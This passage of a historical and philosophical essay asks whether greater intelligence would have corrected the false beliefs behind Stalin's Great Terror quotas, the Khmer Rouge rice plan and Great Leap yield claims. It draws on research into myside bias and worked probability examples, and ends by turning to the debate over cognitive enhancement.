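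Yezhov's ministry, the NKVD, adjusted the figures and turned them into Order 00447, which the Politburo confirmed on 31 July. The order also covered priests, former members of rival parties and veterans of the White armies that had fought the Bolsheviks. As translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions*, it required the police to shoot the "most hostile" and imprison the "less active though also hostile", usually for eight to ten years. Each region received a quota for each group. A panel of three, normally the police chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, decided the cases. An officer in Tyumen later testified that on some days he put 50 or 60 cases an hour before his panel.

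Regional officials could ask for larger quotas. Omsk's first quota was 1,000 executions, and Stalin approved an increase to 8,000. By 10 December its panel had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the local police chief asked Yezhov to approve the last fifty because they exceeded the latest quota.

The NKVD also ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians and others whom it suspected of working for foreign powers. These had no quotas, and regional chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked. More than 111,000 people received death sentences in the Polish operation alone. In the German operation, only a little over a third of the people condemned were German. Jansen and Petrov give these totals:

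| | All sentences | Death sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Order 00447, first quotas | 268,950 | 75,950 |
| Order 00447, final result | 767,397 | 386,798 |
| National operations | 335,513 | 247,157 |

*Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (Khlevniuk, 2015) cites a later count of 740,000 death sentences of all kinds between October 1936 and November 1938, somewhat more than the police records show.

### Evidence that Stalin was afraid

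According to a summary by CRASSH (2017), a Cambridge research centre, the historian James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* that the Soviet leaders' fear of conspiracy and invasion was real but grossly exaggerated, and that the Terror damaged their own interests. An article on History News Network explains how such a fear could grow. Stalin set production targets that nobody could meet, and he and his colleagues mistook the resulting breakdowns and complaints for counter-revolution. They had also spent years expecting an attack by non-existent coalitions of capitalist states.

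By 1937 Soviet leaders had better reasons to expect a war. Khlevniuk points out that on 29 September 1936, the day Yezhov took over the NKVD, the Politburo decided to intervene in the Spanish Civil War. The phrase "fifth column", meaning secret supporters of an enemy, came from that war. In June 1937 Stalin told his military council that the Red Army commanders he had arrested "wanted to make a second Spain in the USSR". Five weeks later Japan attacked China. Khlevniuk concludes that Stalin wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader.

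Stalin's private notes support the view that he believed these enemies were real. *Stalin*, a biography, quotes several that he wrote to Yezhov or on records of interrogations. He praised Yezhov for "cleaning out this Polish spy filth" and told him to beat a prisoner named Unshlikht "for not naming the Polish agents for each region". If Stalin had known that the agents were imaginary, he would have had little reason to want their names, unless he only needed more people to arrest.

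The secrecy of Order 00447 also suggests that Stalin wanted more than scapegoats. Mironov told his officers that the operation was a state secret and that, if they buried bodies in a wood, they should cut the turf first and put it back over the grave. Stalin used show trials to give the public someone to blame for accidents and shortages, but secret executions could not serve that purpose.

The reports that reached Stalin would have alarmed him. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory describes regional leaders warning Stalin of "growing bases for insurgent rebellions". The confessions at the show trials encouraged rumours of mass poisonings. The economic historian Mark Harrison raises the possibility that Stalin was not fully in control, because he relied on information from people who lied to him.

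Stalin's own police fabricated some of the evidence they showed him. On 2 June 1937 Yezhov's deputy told Mironov that Yezhov attached great importance to an underground network in Western Siberia. Mironov supplied false evidence of one, and Yezhov passed it to Stalin. On 28 June the Politburo set up a panel in the region to sentence the supposed rebels to death. Stalin may have believed the report, but he had permitted the police to torture people to get such evidence.

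The American historian J. Arch Getty argues that much of the pressure for mass arrests came from regional party secretaries. The 1936 constitution restored the vote to former kulaks and priests, and Getty thinks Stalin intended to hold elections with more than one candidate. In his account, the secretaries feared losing and pushed Stalin into the arrests. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (Ellman, 2010) also finds that the regions influenced the first quotas and the choice of victims.

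Khlevniuk replies that nobody has shown that the secretaries could force Stalin to do anything. When Stalin issued the directive in July 1937, he had already removed 24 of the 58 first secretaries of republics and regions, and he removed almost all the rest by the end of the year. This is a strong objection to the idea that the secretaries dictated the order, but frightened secretaries may still have exaggerated the danger to prove their loyalty.

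### Evidence that guilt hardly mattered

The NKVD based its first quotas on files about people it already distrusted, so the numbers were not completely arbitrary. But a file recording that a man had once been a kulak did not show that he was plotting anything, and the police did not have to find evidence that he was. A senior officer in Saratov said his chief wanted cases against everyone they had picked up, even people who had committed no specific crime. In Tomsk, researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the case files they studied, and most investigations relied on confessions.

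Mironov once told Yezhov that the evidence in some cases was unconvincing. Yezhov told him to act more boldly, imprisoning people first and later dropping those against whom there was no evidence. In Belorussia the police chief complained that Yezhov had sent him another allocation of old communists to arrest when he had none left. Some regional departments competed over the number of arrests. One officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when they heard they had come second nationally. That fits the institutional account, but Jansen and Petrov find that most regions kept strictly to the quotas Moscow had approved.

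Yezhov and his deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, edited confessions, usually without seeing the prisoner. Frinovsky later said that the investigator decided what the prisoner would confess. Stalin read many of the confessions and told the police how to get more. He wrote "beat, beat!" beside one man's name and, on another document, that there was no need to "check", only to arrest. He also directed preparations for the first big Moscow show trial, in August 1936. His subordinates had a script ready for it, so he could hardly have taken the defendants' words as independent proof of a plot.

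He may have thought that the confessions added false details to a true story. Decades later Kaganovich conceded that the supporters of Trotsky and Bukharin had perhaps not been spies, but said they had been prepared to "come to an agreement against the people". On that view, the leaders sincerely believed that their opponents were dangerous but cared little whether the charges were accurate.

The elections gave them another motive. Yezhov planned to finish the operation by early December 1937, just before the vote on the 12th. In October the leaders decided to allow only one candidate per seat, so former kulaks and priests could no longer win, but the shootings continued. In March 1939 Stalin credited the repressions with the success of the elections.

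Stalin's treatment of the Koreans in the Soviet Far East shows that he had alternatives to execution. He suspected that they would help Japan in a war, much as he suspected Poles and Germans of working for Poland and Germany. In the autumn of 1937, the NKVD deported 171,781 Koreans to Central Asia and arrested about 2,500. Many died on the journey. But if moving one supposed fifth column away from the border was enough, fear alone does not explain why the police shot most of the people they condemned in the Polish operation.

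Stalin ended the mass operations with a decree on 17 November 1938. According to Ellman, the decree blamed enemies and foreign spies inside the NKVD for unjustified mass arrests, and accused them of trying to escape the party's control. Stalin knew this was at least partly false, because he had approved the operations and raised some of the quotas himself. Ellman notes that people who do great harm often believe their own accusations, so Stalin may still have thought that some policemen were traitors.

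In a January 1939 telegram, Stalin defended torture as correct and said that the party leadership had permitted it since 1937. He admitted that policemen he had since removed had tortured honest people they had arrested by accident. So he knew torture had produced false confessions and still wanted to keep using it.

Stalin's record in 1937–38 shows all four faults. He was wrong about the size of the danger and too certain to learn otherwise. In a speech of early 1937, translated as *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work*, he accused party organisations of complacency for failing to find wreckers and spies. By that reasoning, finding no spies only proved that nobody had looked properly, so no evidence could end the search. He also put a very low value on innocent lives, and he wanted people dead whom he could have imprisoned. Judging by his private notes, he probably feared a fifth column,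 but he showed almost no interest in whether a particular prisoner belonged to it.

A critic in Partisan Review (1995) complained that historians such as Getty made Stalin's regime seem less responsible by taking its fantasies seriously, and pointed out that the Nazis had sincerely believed in a Jewish world conspiracy. It is fair to say that sincere belief doesn't make a regime less responsible, but the comparison also supports Harris, because the Nazis' belief helps explain whom they killed.

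### How sure did they need to be?

The historian Roy Medvedev published Yezhov's supposed saying about ten innocent people and one spy, but he probably got it from oral sources, so it is safer to leave it out.

Some milder remarks have better sources. A. I. Uspensky, the police chief of Orenburg, testified in 1939 that Yezhov had told a conference in July 1937 that some innocent people would inevitably die too. According to two other sources, Yezhov said that an extra thousand executions would not matter much. Some of this testimony comes from policemen under arrest, who had good reason to blame Yezhov, but the accounts are similar. Jansen and Petrov guess from the style that Yezhov was repeating Stalin.

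Molotov defended the Terror long afterwards. He said that "one or two out of ten" victims had been innocent, and that Stalin preferred losing an innocent head to hesitating in wartime. Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, recorded that Stalin proposed a toast in November 1937 to destroying all enemies of the state and their families.

If Molotov's figure describes what the leaders believed at the time, they thought their victims were on average 80 to 90 per cent likely to be guilty. The victims they suspected least must have fallen below that average, so the threshold for punishing someone was lower. The formula for the standard of proof then implies that they considered punishing an innocent person less than nine times as bad as missing an enemy, and perhaps less than four times. Even the higher of these upper limits is below Blackstone's ten, and Molotov had every reason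 to exaggerate how often the police were right.

The quotas suggest that the real threshold was much lower. Suppose the police in Omsk had ranked their suspects and started with the most suspicious. The eleven-thousandth person on the list would have been less likely to be guilty than the thousandth. Each time Moscow raised the quota, it lowered the threshold, even though nobody had learned anything new about the people further down. In practice the police did not rank suspects so carefully, and some victims were almost certainly innocent.

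The leaders could also have kept suspects in prison instead of executing them. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* lists a quota of 10,000 executions for people already imprisoned in the NKVD's labour camps. When Uspensky asked what to do with prisoners over seventy, Yezhov told him to shoot them.

Even the ten-to-one saying would not easily justify these shootings. Suppose that shooting an innocent man does 1 unit of harm and freeing an enemy does 10. Suppose also that a camp removes 95 per cent of the danger from a real enemy, and that imprisoning an innocent man is half as bad as shooting him. Shooting a prisoner instead of keeping him in a camp then prevents 0.5 units of harm if he is guilty and causes 0.5 if he is innocent, so someone with those values should shoot him only if he is more likely to be guilty than innocent. No panel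 could have established that in about a minute, so the leaders probably gave innocent lives even less weight than the saying implies.

### Three tonnes of rice per hectare

In Cambodia the hunt for enemies grew partly out of a farming plan, which David Chandler, Ben Kiernan and Chanthou Boua translated in *Pol Pot Plans the Future* (1988). The party drafted the plan in the summer of 1976 for 1977 to 1980, and demanded an average of three tonnes of unhusked rice per hectare. Before the civil war of 1970–75, Cambodian farmers had harvested about one tonne. The leaders expected new canals, dams and revolutionary enthusiasm to make up the difference. They wanted to export the surplus to pay for machinery.

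Under the plan nobody would go hungry, because each person was allowed 312 kilograms of unhusked rice a year. A hypothetical cooperative with 1,000 people and 400 hectares would grow 1,200 tonnes at the planned yield. Its members would eat 312 tonnes, leaving 888 for seed, reserves and the state. At the old yield it would grow only 400 tonnes. If its leaders were afraid to admit this, they might report 1,200 tonnes and send the state a quarter of that, or 300 tonnes. The villagers would then have 100 kilograms each, less than a third of the ration, before setting aside any seed.

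Local officials all over the country faced this choice. Many delivered rice that their people needed to eat or plant, and trucks took it to the army, state warehouses and ports. Some went to China. City people whom the Khmer Rouge had driven into the countryside, known as "new people", often received the worst treatment. Survivors remembered officials telling them that to keep them was no gain and to lose them was no loss.

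The Khmer Rouge leaders went ahead despite a warning from China, which had tried something similar. According to Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's former king, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told two senior Khmer Rouge figures in 1975 to move slowly and not to repeat the mistakes of the Great Leap Forward.

In 1976 the minister of social affairs, Ieng Thirith, visited the north-west, which was supposed to supply much of the rice in the plan. She later told the journalist Elizabeth Becker that the people there had no homes and were very ill. She thought that enemy agents had got into the local leadership and were mistreating people to discredit the revolution, not that the party was asking too much. In 1977 and 1978 the party purged the region's officials and replaced them with people from the south-west, who were often harsher.

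A party report from December 1976 used the same reasoning more generally, so the leaders had an explanation for the plan's failure before the plan had started. The report described a sickness inside the party and compared hidden traitors to microbes that would do great damage if the leaders waited.

### The confessions at S-21

The party sent many of its suspects to S-21, a prison in a former school in Phnom Penh run by Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch. Chandler studied the prison's records in *Voices from S-21* (1999). Interrogators tortured prisoners into writing long confessions that named accomplices. Prisoners claimed to have worked for the CIA, the Soviet KGB or Vietnam, and sometimes for more than one. Officials from the countryside also confessed to spoiling crops and starving people to turn them against the party.

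Every such confession gave the leaders names of new suspects and apparent proof that the plan was sound but saboteurs had ruined it. After being tortured in 1977, Hu Nim, the information minister, confessed to working for the CIA, and prison staff killed him that July. The court that later tried Duch in Cambodia counted at least 12,272 victims at S-21, including children.

Duch, who ran the prison, told the court that he had never fully believed the confessions and thought they were at most about 40 per cent true. He had also told interviewers that anyone the party arrested had to die. So innocence could not save a prisoner, and Duch knew that much of the evidence was false. His statements do not establish what Pol Pot believed. Duch was also defending himself, and had a motive to present himself as a frightened subordinate who saw through the lies.

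The purges weakened Pol Pot, which suggests that he really suspected his victims. His government killed many of its own experienced commanders while it was fighting Vietnam. Some who escaped fled to Vietnam and returned with the invasion that overthrew him. As Leader Maynard argues of other cases, killing that damages the killer's own cause is evidence that he was mistaken. Vietnam was also a real enemy, so some of Pol Pot's fears were better founded than Stalin's. But fear of Vietnamese agents did not require him to let Duch kill prisoners' children.

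### What the tribunal found

The tribunal that Cambodia set up with the United Nations considered the famine again in a later trial, and in 2018 it convicted Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, and Khieu Samphan, the head of state. The judges found that the leadership had received reports of food shortages and illness but kept its demands in place. They treated many deaths from hunger and exhaustion in cooperatives and at construction sites as murder.

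Under the legal standard the judges used, a person was guilty if he imposed conditions that he knew were likely to kill and accepted that result, even if he did not want anyone to die. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the leaders had little regard for the victims, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to starve them. Nuon Chea's lawyers argued that the leaders had wanted to feed the people and that disloyal regional chiefs had sabotaged their policy. Even if some chiefs were disloyal, the leaders could have lowered the target and stopped exporting rice.

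The rice plan began with a false belief about yields. An accurate figure might have changed the plan in 1976, because the leaders needed a surplus to pay for their machinery. But their certainty soon became the greater fault. They blamed reports of hunger on sabotage so that they would not have to reconsider the target. The continued deliveries and exports show how little they valued the people who went hungry. At S-21 the party wanted its prisoners dead, whether or not Pol Pot believed they were traitors.

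### Why quotas are a problem for the belief account

A planner who fully values every life can still starve a region if he wrongly expects a record harvest. That kind of mistake cannot explain a quota of executions, because whoever sets the quota is ordering the deaths.

Correcting a mistake about one suspect would not have reduced the number of executions as long as the quota stayed the same. If an investigator in Omsk had proved that a man on his list was harmless, the police could have shot somebody else. In a famine, by contrast, an accurate count of one village's grain could save people there even if the leaders still misunderstood farming.

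Defenders of the belief account can reply that Stalin was mistaken about the population as a whole. He thought war was coming and that thousands of hidden enemies would help the invader, but he could not tell who they were. A general who bombs a city also accepts some civilian deaths without knowing who the victims will be. Moscow called the quotas "limits", and regions needed permission to exceed them, so they can look like an attempt to contain the killing. If Stalin had learned that there was no fifth column, he would have had much less reason to order the executions.

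This reply explains the scale and timing of the Terror well, and the destruction of the Red Army's high command is hard to understand without it. But Moscow encouraged regions to request more executions, and it approved the execution of people already in the camps. Belief alone explains those deaths only if Stalin thought even elderly prisoners under guard were a serious danger. If he did not, he had them shot because he placed almost no value on their lives, and better intelligence about spies would not have changed that.

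## Would greater intelligence have corrected the beliefs?

Many of the beliefs behind these deaths were plainly false. Densely planted rice competes for light, and few if any of the people on Omsk's execution lists can have been plotting a revolt. Better reasoning could have exposed such mistakes only if intelligence generally makes people's factual beliefs more accurate, if it still does so when a fact threatens their loyalties or their power, and if the leaders' own mistakes were the kind that reasoning can correct. Psychologists have tested the first two conditions on ordinary people, but for the third we have only the historical record.

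### Intelligence and economic beliefs

Some of the most encouraging evidence concerns economics. *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists* (Caplan and Miller 2010) used the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults that includes a short vocabulary test, which researchers treat as a rough measure of intelligence. Caplan had found earlier that education was by far the best predictor of whether a non-economist would share the average economist's beliefs. When he and Miller controlled for intelligence, the effect of education fell sharply and intelligence became the best predictor.

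Caplan and Miller took this as another reason to think that economists are right and the public is wrong. But intelligent people may just be quicker to pick up the opinions of other educated people. Their agreement also can't settle every question. The Psychologist reports Frederick's argument that it makes sense to copy people of higher cognitive ability in financial matters, but that Einstein's preference for apples is irrelevant to somebody choosing between an apple and an orange. Caplan and Miller agreed. By the same reasoning, a clever person's view deserves extra weight on whether price controls cause shortages, but perhaps not on how many peasants' lives a steel mill is worth.

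Later research gives weaker support. In a follow-up post, Caplan quotes a review which found that people with higher test scores tend to be more conservative about the economy and less conservative about social questions. But the correlation with economic conservatism, pooled across studies, is only about 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of that correlation may be due to cleverer people earning more. People can also hold conservative views about the economy without understanding it.

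The benefits look more consistent in health. According to the review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, people who think analytically and handle numbers well are generally better at telling true health claims from false ones.

This evidence is hard to apply to Moscow in 1930. Americans can read economists freely and agree with them without risk, whereas Chayanov was in prison. Economists in 2010 had also seen how central planning turned out, while an intelligent reader in the late 1930s would have found Lange defending it and Hayek attacking it. Intelligence probably helps people find the best expert opinion, but that is useful only if the experts are right and free to speak.

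### When a fact threatens a person's side

People tend to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what they already think, which psychologists call myside bias. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have studied whether intelligent people do this less. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students were told the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students were just as biased as the rest.

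The researchers also compared students' opinions on 15 other questions where they had found a bias. Smokers, for example, were less willing to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more intelligent students on any of these questions. University students vary less in intelligence than the general population does, so the experiments could have missed a modest link between intelligence and bias. But intelligence did help when researchers told people to set their own opinions aside, as in a test of logic. Intelligent people seem to be better at doing this but no better at noticing when they should, and nobody in the Politburo was likely to tell Stalin to set his opinions aside.

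The same research group found that several other errors have little to do with intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* includes base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common or rare something is, among these errors. A policeman makes this error if he finds a suspect's foreign relatives incriminating and forgets that only one suspect in a thousand is a spy.

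Liberals and conservatives also show about the same amount of myside bias. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined the results of many studies and found an average effect of 0.245, measured as a correlation. The effect was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

Intelligence may even make the bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some people the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In an example of such a table from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and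 conclude that gun control goes with more crime. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without it, so the figures favour gun control.

Kahan and colleagues also tested how well each person reasoned with numbers. When the table was about skin cream, high scorers did much better than low scorers. When it was about guns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. Low scorers were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly if the data supported their side than if it contradicted it. For high scorers, the gap was 45 points. Apparently the high scorers accepted the easy, wrong answer when they liked it and did the sums when they didn't. The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could have been small.

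Kahan and colleagues think this kind of reasoning serves the individual's interests. One citizen's opinion about guns doesn't change the law, but they can lose friends for holding the wrong one. A county official in Henan in 1959 had a much stronger motive of the same kind, because reporting the harvest honestly probably wouldn't have changed Beijing's policy and might have got him branded a rightist. The explanation fits Mao and Stalin less well, because a leader's false belief about the harvest does affect policy and can ruin his own plans.

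### What the later studies found

Most attempts to repeat Kahan's result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had suggested that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the same numbers in the table and added four topics, including immigration and taxes.

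People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But better numerical ability improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not people liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. Kahan found the reverse, though the difference between the two halves here could be due to chance.

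Some political topics produce no measurable bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well whichever answer was correct.

The newest studies also find that ability and knowledge make little difference to the size of the bias. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in Britain to rate news messages. People who tended to stop and reflect were, if anything, slightly less biased about politics. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 Germans to judge whether 20 statements about climate and migration were true. Half of the correct answers suited the left and half suited the right, so a person who did much better on one half showed a bias. The size of this bias was almost uncorrelated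 with education (0.01) and rose slightly with political knowledge (a correlation of 0.15).

Stolp and colleagues also found that values, such as attachment to tradition or concern about the climate, predicted the direction of the bias better than party loyalty did. This makes it harder to separate beliefs from values, because what people want influences which facts they get right.

Stanovich now puts more hope in actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own opinion. His group suggests that people who think this way can separate a claim from their own political identity, according to PsyPost's *Actively open minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*. However, two studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found that neither this habit nor cognitive reflection was associated with less myside bias. Han, Jayawickreme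 and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, found more bias among humble and open-minded people, who nevertheless judged arguments for their own side more accurately. These people may have already thought about the issue and found the other side's arguments weak.

There is good evidence that the bias is real and that intelligence does little to reduce it, though the claim that intelligence makes people more biased now looks doubtful. More intelligent people still tend to make fewer mistakes, and in the largest test of Kahan's claim they made fewer even when the truth was unwelcome. This gives the belief account some support, though none of the people tested had a career or a revolution that depended on the answer.

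### Qian Xuesen and the sunlight

Qian Xuesen had been a leading rocket scientist in California before he returned to China in 1955, and by the end of 1956 he was running the country's missile research. In June 1958 he turned his attention to wheat yields, just after Suiping County in Henan had announced two record harvests. The county claimed 2,105 jin per mu (about 16 tonnes per hectare) on 8 June and 3,530 jin (about 26 tonnes) on 12 June. A very good modern wheat crop yields about 10 tonnes per hectare.

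Four days after the second announcement, Qian published a short article on how much grain a field could produce. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, quotes the calculation. Qian assumed that plants could use 30 per cent of the sunlight that falls on a field in a year and would turn 30 per cent of this into nourishment, a fifth of which would be edible grain. He concluded that the yield could be more than 40,000 jin per mu, or about 300 tonnes per hectare.

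On these assumptions, 1.8 per cent of the sunlight would become grain. A hectare of northern China receives very roughly 50 million megajoules of sunlight a year, and a kilogram of grain contains about 16 megajoules. Qian's percentages therefore give about 56 tonnes per hectare, less than a fifth of the yield he announced. Even 56 tonnes was impossible to achieve, because crops run short of water, nutrients and space long before they run out of sunlight. Qian also put current yields at two or three thousand jin, so he seems to have believed Suiping's figures.

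Historians dispute how much the article influenced Mao. Li Rui, one of Mao's former secretaries, recalled Mao saying that he had believed in the enormous yields because of what Qian wrote. Qian's defenders say that a journalist put the article together, but Qian made a similar argument in a science magazine in 1959. County officials were already inventing harvests before the article appeared, and Mao wanted to believe them, so at most Qian gave him a scientific reason to do so.

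Censorship has made Qian's later life harder to study. *历史研究遭遇政治规矩* ("Historical Research Meets Political Rules"), by Hua and Wang, compares Iris Chang's biography of Qian with the translation published in Beijing. The translation is mostly faithful about his youth, but the cuts become heavier as his life goes on, and the last of the 25 chapters is missing.

Qian was intelligent enough to find his own mistake. But he was working outside his field, and the country's leaders would welcome his answer. His reputation made the error more persuasive than it would have been coming from a county official.

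### Degrees from Paris

Several Khmer Rouge leaders had studied in Paris, which very few Cambodians of their generation could do. Khieu Samphan earned a doctorate in economics there in 1959. His thesis argued that Cambodia should depend less on foreign trade and build its own industry, but it did not propose emptying the cities or abolishing money. Hou Yuon had received his doctorate in Paris a few years earlier, with a thesis on the peasantry. He reportedly objected to the evacuation of the cities and disappeared soon after the Khmer Rouge took power. Pol Pot went to Paris in 1949 to study radio electronics, failed his exams and came home without a degree.

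A degree reflects opportunity as well as ability, so these careers are only weak evidence about intelligence. But the leadership included a trained economist, Khieu Samphan, who could have compared the rice target with the yields farmers had been getting. He remained head of state until the regime fell.

People with much less schooling sometimes understood more. Peng Dehuai, who had left school as a child, came to doubt the Great Leap's harvest figures after visiting villages in 1958. The peasants Liu Shaoqi visited in 1961 understood, without studying economics, that their disaster was mostly man-made.

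Visiting the villages did not always correct mistaken beliefs, though. Ieng Thirith, who had studied English literature in Paris, went to north-western Cambodia and still blamed enemy agents for what she saw. Such ideas were not limited to the educated, since Yezhov had very little schooling and claimed to find spies everywhere. Peng, Liu and Thirith all saw suffering that they could have reported accurately, but Thirith explained it differently.

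### How much should a failure change a planner's mind?

Two people can reason equally well from the same evidence and still disagree if they started with different beliefs. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* describes research showing that the most reflective American liberals and conservatives are further apart on climate change than the least reflective. Loyalty to a side may explain this, but so may their different prior beliefs.

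To calculate the effect of a starting belief, suppose a planner is 95 per cent sure that his plan for the farms is sound. He thinks that, because of saboteurs, even a sound plan has a 20 per cent chance of a shortfall in any year, and that an unsound plan has a 90 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 such plans, he would expect 950 to be sound and 50 to be unsound. In the first year, 190 of the sound plans and 45 of the unsound ones would fall short. So if his own plan falls short that year, he should still be 81 per cent sure that it is sound (190 out of 235).

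The same calculation gives his confidence after further shortfalls. The last column is for a planner who starts out 99.9 per cent sure.

| Independent shortfalls | Starting at 95% | Starting at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 48% | 98% |
| 3 | 17% | 92% |
| 4 | 4% | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | 35% |

After three bad harvests, the planner who started at 95 per cent should think his plan is probably unsound. The other planner should still be 92 per cent sure of his, and it would take five bad harvests to bring him below 50 per cent. His reasoning contains no error, so a more intelligent planner with the same starting belief would reach the same figure. Greater intelligence could help him only by making him less certain at the start.

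Mao seems to have started out very confident. Schmalzer quotes a 1949 essay in which Mao wrote that people led by the Communist Party could perform "every kind of miracle" and that all pessimistic views were "utterly groundless". During the Great Leap, officials treated doubts about the harvest as this kind of pessimism.

The shortfalls also have to be independent. If one drought ruins the crop in three provinces, the planner learns little more than he would from one province, and he will lose confidence too quickly if he counts it as three failures.

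False reports do more damage. Suppose the harvest fails but frightened officials report a success, and the planner believes them. He thinks a sound plan has an 80 per cent chance of success and an unsound one only 10 per cent. By reasoning correctly from one false report, he raises his confidence that the plan is sound from 95 to 99.3 per cent, even though it isn't. A shrewder planner would ask whether his officials would have reported a success anyway, and if so he would learn nothing from the report. Mao knew by the end of 1958 that frightened officials were exaggerating, so he could have drawn this conclusion without being any cleverer.

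Even at 17 per cent, a planner may continue if he values the goal enough or the victims little enough.

### When failure counts as proof of sabotage

The planner in the example allows for some saboteurs. If he instead thinks they are everywhere, he may give a sound plan an 80 per cent chance of falling short, nearly as high as the 90 per cent he gives an unsound one. A shortfall is then very weak evidence against the plan, and three in a row lower his confidence that it is sound only from 95 to 93 per cent.

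Stalin's doctrine that enemies would fight harder as socialism came closer to victory was worse still. Someone who believed it could expect more sabotage when the plan was working, and so might give a sound plan a 95 per cent chance of a shortfall. Each shortfall would then make him slightly more confident that the plan was sound.

These calculations are correct, but they rely on a false belief about how many saboteurs there are. To correct that belief, the planner needs evidence that would look different if there were no saboteurs. Confessions are useless for this if the police torture everyone until they confess. Removing the supposed saboteurs and seeing whether the shortfalls continue would help more. If the planner expects only a 5 per cent chance of another shortfall once they are gone, and one occurs, his confidence should fall from 93 to 43 per cent.

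The Khmer Rouge came close to testing its sabotage theory when it replaced the north-west's officials and the region remained hungry. A leader who treated sabotage as a hypothesis would have begun to doubt it, but the party kept looking for traitors. It could always suppose that the purge had missed some, just as Charles Freeman could always change the date he expected his daughter to be resurrected.

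An intelligent leader might have seen the weakness in this reasoning, or he might have invented better reasons for the next purge. The psychological evidence doesn't show that clever people usually invent better reasons, but it gives little reason to expect them to see the weakness when the belief protects their position. Intelligence also doesn't seem to make people more generous to opponents. A preregistered study by Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more political hostility and favouritism. Expressing dislike in a survey is very different from ordering an arrest, but the result doesn't support the hope that cleverer leaders would have seen fewer enemies.

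### Which mistakes were within reach

A more intelligent leader would probably have caught the mistakes about crops, because someone who understood experiments would have wanted trial plots before applying close planting or deep ploughing to a whole country. He could have admitted that the seedlings were dying without giving up socialism, as long as nobody had made close planting a test of loyalty. In China, Mao's idea of "proletarian science" made it one, so intelligence would have helped most before 1958, while agronomists could still discuss plant spacing as a technical matter.

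Officials could also have checked their plans with simple arithmetic. In Guangshan County the grain quota looked moderate only because officials had exaggerated the harvest. Someone good with figures would have asked what would happen to the villagers if the declared harvest was wrong by half, and could have set the quota low enough to leave them food either way. Similarly, Cambodia's planners already had the facts to work out how much rice each person would have left if yields did not rise, but they would have needed some doubt about their target to do so.

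Hayek's argument against central planning is harder to grasp, and very intelligent people rejected it for decades. A cleverer Stalin might have understood it or designed a more sophisticated plan instead. He would have been more likely to notice particular failures, such as the loss of horses before the tractors arrived, because these threatened production as well as peasants.

The belief in hidden enemies would have been harder to correct, because enemies who conceal themselves are expected to leave little evidence, so a lack of evidence is easy to explain. Better reasoning about probabilities would have shown that one likely spy could not justify a thousand arrests, and this might have saved many people if Stalin had wanted to avoid killing the innocent. But he showed little interest in whether particular prisoners were guilty, and a cleverer police force could have written more consistent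 confessions for them.

The belief that history was bound to end in communism was the hardest to correct. It included no date for communism's arrival, so no famine could disprove it, and its defenders could describe every disaster as a stage on the way. A more intelligent believer might have noticed that a theory consistent with any harvest couldn't help anyone decide how much grain to take. Many intelligent Marxists came to doubt that communism was inevitable, but often only after years of disappointment, and Bukharin and Trotsky never did.

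## What this means for trusting idealists with enhanced intelligence

A more intelligent Mao would probably have tried close planting on a few plots before imposing it on the whole country, but he might still have purged Peng Dehuai. Philosophers were already arguing in 2008 about whether it is safe to make people smarter without also making them morally better. People who want smarter humans to deal with advanced AI now disagree about the same question.

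### Cleverer people or better people

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science keeps making biological and nuclear weapons easier to build, so a handful of malicious people can do ever more damage, and that cognitive enhancement would speed up the science. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. Making everyone cleverer may not change that person's mind, and it may put the weapon within reach years earlier. Persson and Savulescu saw this as a reason not to enhance intelligence unless moral enhancement, an improvement in people's motives, goes with it. They accepted that there were also reasons in favour, and did not try to decide which were stronger.

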